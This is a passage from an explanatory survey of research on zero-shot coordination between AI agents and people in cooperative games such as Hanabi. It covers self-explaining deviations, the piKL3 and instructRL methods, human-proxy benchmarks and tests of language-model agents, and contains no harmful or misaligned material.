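A larger limitation, which the 2021 paper acknowledges, is that off-belief agents cannot adapt to a partner during a game or establish new conventions as they play, as people can. This is because they keep interpreting the partner's moves through the same fixed policy. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) adds shared attention as another signal for coordination. This signal arises within the game, so it does not depend on the game's symmetries.

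### Signals that explain themselves

People sometimes communicate by doing something that would normally be a mistake. *Self-Explaining Deviations for Coordination* (Hu, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a caller who rang the emergency services in Oregon and ordered a pizza. The dispatcher said it was the wrong number, but the caller insisted. The dispatcher then realised the caller could not speak freely, and sent the police to a case of domestic violence.

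A self-explaining deviation is a move that the blueprint, a normal way of playing that both players know, would almost never make. The other player works out a response from that move and from what both players know. The move and the response both depart from the blueprint, and together they must be expected to do at least as well as following it.

In one toy example, Alice is on a balcony and Bob is beside a lever that releases either a trampoline or a tiger. Only Alice can see which. If she jumps, Bob should realise that the lever releases the trampoline, since jumping would otherwise be senseless, and pull it. But if both start by doing nothing, neither gains by changing their behaviour alone. Two standard learning algorithms found the solution in only two of 44 runs.

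The researchers' own algorithm, IMPROVISED, found it every time. Before each move, both players use their common knowledge to work out which response to each unexpected move would bring the largest average gain. Alice then checks her private information and departs from the blueprint only if she expects a better result than following it would bring. If Bob sees a move that the blueprint rules out, he makes the response they both calculated.

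Expert Hanabi players use a similar trick called a finesse. In a three-player game, the first player gives the third a hint that means "play this card", although the card does not yet fit. The second player has just drawn the missing card but cannot see it. Knowing that the hint would otherwise lead the third player to misplay, the second player plays the new card blind, and the third player's card then fits.

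Hu and colleagues tested 200 positions where a finesse would work, with a policy that imitates human play as the blueprint. The blueprint alone never attempted one. SPARTA, which assumes that the other players will stick to the blueprint, made 15. IMPROVISED made 51, or 62 in a version that maximises the chance of an improvement rather than its average size. Over full games, it raised the average score from 17.8 to 23.54. However, the method needs many simulated games for each decision. It also doesn't solve the problem of coordinating with strangers, because although players need not agree on a particular signal, they must share a blueprint and all run the same algorithm.

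### Language models in the cat-and-dog game

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested language models on the cat-and-dog game. Unlike Hanabi agents, these models can read the rules and reason about them in words. They were told to aim for high scores with independently developed partners, but many still used the light, despite the risk of relying on a code they hadn't agreed on. Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned it on regardless of which animal they saw, so it told Bob nothing.

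Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" to mean "cat", so it did well with copies of itself. In one failed game, it wrote in its reasoning that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, but it chose one anyway to avoid losing 5 points. Its partner, GPT-5.2, treated "dog" as the natural meaning.

More capable models were not reliably better. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, nearly always removed the barrier. GPT-5.2 did so about 75% of the time, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 6% to 11% of trials, depending on how much it reasoned before answering. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 5 went from never removing the barrier to removing it 74% of the time, but GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 to 0.86 because it became more likely to assume a shared convention that did not exist.

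The models did better in the trampoline-and-tiger game. Several wrote programs that found the solution, because they could reason about both players changing their behaviour at once instead of relying on trial and error.

Hayler and colleagues then gave the agents a short text of coordination principles, assuming that independent developers could agree to share one. Under these principles, agents should avoid any signalling code that an equivalent code could replace, and any division of roles that could just as well be reversed. In a test with four models, every pairing then earned the safe 5 points in every game, although each pairing played only five games.

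The same text made agents too cautious when they had time to establish a convention. In a ten-round version of the game without the text, GPT-5.2 averaged 82.71 points in total with a copy of itself, and Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.80. With the text, both took the safe option in every round and scored 50. Hayler and colleagues expect off-belief learning to have the same weakness, since an agent that treats its partner's past moves as random will discard any convention the two have just established.

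## What does it take to coordinate with real people?

Other-play and off-belief learning don't use records of human play. But people who play Hanabi have habits, and an agent can learn them from past games. Hu took this approach in his later work at Meta. At Stanford, he tried having a person tell the agent in a few words how to play.

### Why copying people is not enough

The simplest way to use human games is behavioural cloning, in which a neural network learns to predict recorded moves and then plays the one it rates most likely. In 2022, Hu and colleagues trained such a network on about 240,000 two-player games from Board Game Arena. It predicted 63.6% of the moves in games not used in training, and averaged 19.72 points when playing with itself.

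That is more than the 15.88 points people averaged in the training games, partly because always choosing the most likely move avoids many individual mistakes. But it is much less than good players score. Strong players think ahead, while the copy only reproduces their immediate choices. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) report the same problem in other games in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. For example, a chess network that copies players rated 1900 to 1999 plays below their level except in very fast games.

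A common next step is to freeze the copy and train a second agent as its best response. This would be ideal if the copy were perfect, but the second agent can discover odd moves that no person would make and that happen to make the copy play better. The copy never saw such moves in its training data, so its good replies are accidental, and a real partner would probably be confused. Hu and colleagues' best response averaged 23.19 points with the copy, which they considered suspiciously high for such a weak partner.

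### Searching without straying from human play

Jacob and colleagues' answer was piKL, a search method that looks for good moves but stays close to a human copy. The KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. PiKL chooses action $a$ with probability

$$P(a) \propto \pi_{\text{human}}(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

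Here $\pi_{\text{human}}(a)$ is the copy's probability of taking action $a$, and $Q(a)$ is the search's estimate of the score if the agent takes it. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the agent closer to human habits. These probabilities maximize the agent's expected score minus $\lambda$ times their divergence from the copy's probabilities.

Suppose people choose action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time, but search gives B an expected score of 21 points and A only 20. With $\lambda = 10$, the agent chooses B about 11% of the time, almost as rarely as people do. It chooses B 23% of the time with $\lambda = 1$ and 86% of the time with $\lambda = 0.25$. In cooperative games, always taking the action with the highest probability works better in practice. An agent that does this would switch from A to B once $\lambda$ fell below about 0.46.

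An agent can become stronger and more humanlike at the same time. In Go, adding search to a model that imitates professional players raised its accuracy at predicting their moves from 57.8% to 58.5% and made it much stronger. In chess, search improved accuracy more for higher-rated players, which Jacob and colleagues suggest is because stronger players plan more deeply.

They also applied piKL to Diplomacy, a seven-player board game in which everyone moves at once and rivals often need to cooperate. In the version without messages, an agent with $\lambda = 0.1$ predicted human moves about as well as the copy and scored 1.4 times as much. Hu co-wrote the paper, but his main contribution was extending piKL to Hanabi. He also co-wrote the 2022 paper on Cicero, Meta's agent that plays Diplomacy with people and negotiates with them in writing.

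### The three steps of piKL3

Hu and colleagues' 2022 method for Hanabi, piKL3, uses the idea three times. They first built better stand-ins for human partners. Simulated players used piKL to play 250,000 new games, each drawing its $\lambda$ at random from ranges centred on 1, 2, 5 and 10. The games varied from roughly average human play to very strong play that still resembled it. The search estimated the hidden cards with the belief model from *Learned Belief Search*. A new network then learned to imitate these games, with $\lambda$ as an extra input that sets its skill level. Playing with itself, it averaged between 21.81 and 22.66 points, depending on the setting, compared with 19.72 for the original copy. Generating the games took 500 graphics processors 42 hours.

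In the second step, Hu and colleagues trained an agent to best respond to these improved partners. To discourage the agent from exploiting the partners' quirks, they added $\lambda \log \pi_{\text{human}}(a)$, with $\lambda = 0.1$, to each action's value when the agent chose its moves. In the example above, this term would favor A over B by only 0.22 points, too little to outweigh B's higher value. When two actions are almost equally good, the term makes the agent prefer the one that people usually choose.

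Even this agent may blunder when a person leads it into a position unlike any in its training. Hu and colleagues therefore added a search during real games, since simulating a few moves ahead often exposes a serious mistake. This time the search stays close to the best response, with $\lambda = 2$. A one-point advantage would then raise an action's probability from 10% to only 15%, but a 20-point advantage, such as saving a game the team would otherwise lose, would raise it above 99.9%.

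### Tests with human players

For the first test, Hu and colleagues recruited 56 people of varying skill through Reddit, Discord, advertisements and other channels. Each played one game with piKL3, one with an ordinary best response to the human copy, and one with a human expert who had played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. The order was random, chat was off, and all the players had random usernames. The agents paused before moving, which made them harder to recognise as AI.

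| Testers | With human experts | With ordinary best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that piKL3 outperformed human experts at this task, but the evidence is fairly weak. piKL3's average was 2.64 points higher, with standard errors of 1.28 for piKL3 and 1.47 for the experts. If the two averages are treated as independent, that lead is only about 1.4 times its own standard error, and a difference that size could easily arise by chance. Each tester played with both kinds of partner, so a comparison within testers might be more precise, but it can't be made from the published averages alone.

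Expert testers did better with a human expert than with piKL3, probably because both humans had learned the same well-known conventions. But the 42 other testers averaged 11.7 points with the human experts and 16.5 with piKL3. So the experts' difficulty was with less experienced strangers. Many of the experts usually play with people they know, and the two-player game is not especially popular among advanced players.

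The ordinary best response averaged 16.7 with those 42 testers, slightly more than piKL3. Over all 56, piKL3 scored less than half a point higher, a difference Hu and colleagues say is not significant. The test therefore provides some evidence that training with human data helps agents coordinate with strangers, but hardly any evidence that piKL3's three steps help further.

Hu and colleagues suspected that the extra steps would help more with strong partners, so they ran a second experiment with experts. Each expert played up to 20 games, alternating between the two agents and earning 60 cents per point. The experts averaged 22.23 points with piKL3 over 113 games and 21.21 with the ordinary best response over 111 (p = 0.097). Their games were perfect 32% of the time with piKL3 and 23% with the best response (p = 0.058). Both differences were in the expected direction, but neither met the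 usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The researchers lacked the budget to test each step separately.

These experts knew which agent they were playing with and could learn its habits from one game to the next. That may help explain why they scored higher than the expert testers in the first experiment, who played with piKL3 only once.

### Telling an agent how to play

Few activities have 240,000 recorded examples. People who want to work together often agree on a plan first, and Hu and Sadigh (2023) built that step into training in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*. Hu had also used language in a 2019 paper he led at Facebook, in which he and his colleagues trained one model to write instructions in a real-time strategy game and another to carry them out.

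The method, instructRL, replaces the human copy with a language model. Before training, a person writes an instruction, and the language model assigns each action a starting probability based on how well it fits the instruction. These probabilities form a prior, $p_{\text{LLM}}(a)$. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as usual, except that the agent adds $\lambda \log p_{\text{LLM}}(a)$ to each action's value. The game's score still determines what counts as good play, and the prior steers the agent towards one of many equally good conventions.

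Hu and Sadigh first tried this in a small game with five balls, some worth one point and the rest worth minus one. Alice can see the values and says a number from 1 to 5. Bob, who cannot see them, picks a ball or quits. Once he picks a ball, its value becomes minus one. Ordinary training produces teams that play perfectly but use baffling codes, such as one in which Bob picks ball 4 when he hears "2". Hu and Sadigh instead told Bob to select the same number as his partner. In all ten runs, he learned to do this and to quit when Alice repeated a number, which meant that no good balls remained. The instruction did not mention quitting, and the small language model they used could not infer when to quit, so Bob learned that by trial and error.

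In Hanabi, Hu and his colleagues trained one agent to treat colour hints as a request to play the cards, and another to treat rank hints that way. They described the partner's last move to GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, and asked whether each possible action fitted the agent's instruction. The two agents averaged 23.78 and 23.92 points in self-play, against 23.96 for an agent without instructions, so following a specified convention barely lowered their scores.

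Ten people then played one game under each of three conditions. They averaged 9.80 points with the agent that had no instructions and 7.80 with an instructed agent whose instruction they had not seen. When they had read the instruction, they averaged 18.70 and lost all their lives in one game, compared with five and six in the other conditions.

The large difference, though from a small sample, suggests that the agents were no easier for strangers to understand than ordinary ones, and that people did better because they knew the convention. Hu and Sadigh did not describe the ordinary agent's habits to anyone, so the test cannot show how much of the gain would come from explaining any agent's play. Their ordinary agent mixed colour and rank hints, though, which would make its play harder to sum up in a sentence.

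### A common test with human proxies

Studies with people are slow, expensive and hard to compare, since each one recruits different players. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) offered a shared substitute: human proxies, which are agents trained to play like people. They collected 101,096 two-player games from the website hanab.live, whose players follow a published family of conventions. They trained agents to imitate the play in these games, then improved them through reinforcement learning, with a penalty for departing from the imitated play. When paired with themselves, the resulting two-player proxies lose all their lives in at most 0.1% of games, compared with 11% to 18% for agents trained only by imitation. The proxies still predict 63% of human moves.

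To stop entrants from tailoring agents to the proxies, the organisers keep the proxies on a private server and limit each entrant to 1,000 games. They also released only a small share of the data, including 1,858 two-player games.

| Agent | Human games used in training | Average with the two-player proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Best response, full dataset | 101,096 | 22.59 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 |
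| Best response, public dataset | 1,858 | 19.41 |
| Other-play | None | 13.91 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 |
| Behavioural cloning, public dataset | 1,858 | 2.12 |

With plenty of human data, a simple best response comes close to the 22.76 that the proxies themselves score. This result may overstate how well the method works, because its training partner and the proxies learned from the same games. With limited data, off-belief learning does better despite using no human games. The small dataset is still more useful than the very low score of direct copying suggests, since a best response to that weak copy scored 19.41.

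Other-play's average score combines two very different kinds of game. Its median was 19, so at least half of its games went reasonably well, but many others must have ended at or near zero.

Dizdarević and colleagues also tested one language model, DeepSeek-R1, without special training. It averaged 5.43 points with the two-player proxies, or 9.91 when its prompt described the human conventions. It did better with three players, scoring 14.62, the highest of the methods restricted to the public data, although that test did not include off-belief learning. The model played only 100 games.

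*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison, testing 17 language models in full Hanabi with two to five players. The best ones averaged about 15 to 18 points, and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2 with two players. These scores are not comparable with the challenge's, because teams kept their points after losing all their lives and usually consisted of copies of one model. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since. When Ramesh and colleagues put one stronger model into teams of a weaker one, the score was between what each model achieved with copies of itself. These mixed teams showed no sign of the collapse that occurs when self-play agents from different training runs play together.

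Language models still misread one another's conventions. In a reduced version of Hanabi, Hayler and colleagues found that failures often arose when the player receiving a hint assumed every hinted card was meant to be played, while the player giving it did not.

### Does success among agents carry over to people?

Much of the research on zero-shot coordination rests on the hope that agents able to work with independently trained partners will also work with people. The challenge gives this hope some support, because self-play, other-play and off-belief learning rank in the same order with the human proxies as in cross-play.

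However, cross-play is a poor guide to how well an agent will do with people. Other-play and level 4 off-belief agents were only two points apart in the 2021 cross-play tests, but seven points apart with the challenge's proxies. The near-perfect cross-play that Forkel and colleagues achieved with a large entropy bonus therefore does not show how well their agents would do with people.

Scores also depend on which people the proxies are based on. Level 4 agents scored over four points more with the hanab.live proxies than with the earlier proxy based on Board Game Arena. The newer proxies are stronger players, which probably explains some of the difference, but the off-belief agents also happen to share a central habit with the hanab.live community.

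Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) developed a way to measure such habits in *The Convention Gap*. They calculated each play's chance of failing, given only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards, and compared this with how often plays actually failed. In games between people on hanab.live, 31.4% of plays would be expected to fail on that basis, but only 5.3% did. The difference of 26 percentage points suggests how much players gain from reading more into each other's moves. The difference was less than 2 points for level 1 off-belief agents and about 22 for level 5 agents, which Hu and colleagues released but did not report on in their paper.

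Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, broke the figure down by situation. When a player played a card immediately after a colour hint, the gap was about 41 points for people and 40 for level 5 agents. Both groups treated a colour hint as a sign that the card was playable, though people learned this from a published guide and the agents developed it in training.

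A purely informative hint can mislead people who expect a hint to prompt an action. Fukushima and colleagues analysed 2,040 older games in which people played with one of three rule-based agents. One, Outer, gave informative hints without considering what the person would do next. The other two chose hints to prompt a particular action. Outer's hints ruled out the most possibilities across the person's hand, but when people played a card straight after one, the play failed 31% of the time, compared with about 8% after hints from the other two. This may partly explain why level 1 off-belief agents do less well with human proxies than higher-level agents do.

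Other human conventions have no equivalent in the agents. On hanab.live, players sometimes give a hint about one card to get their partner to play a different one, as in the finesse. Fukushima and Puphal examined 193 cases in which people played a card that had received no hints, just after a colour hint about another card. Based on the literal information in the hints, 70% of these plays should have failed, but fewer than 6% did. Level 5 agents rarely attempt such plays. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that the method may be the obstacle, since each level interprets hints through a fixed earlier policy that never uses them this way.

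They also found that copies trained on human games keep the conventions people share with off-belief agents but lose these indirect ones. If the challenge's proxies have the same weakness, an off-belief agent will score higher with them than it would with the people they imitate. Dizdarević and colleagues left it to future work to have people play with the proxies and compare them with human partners.
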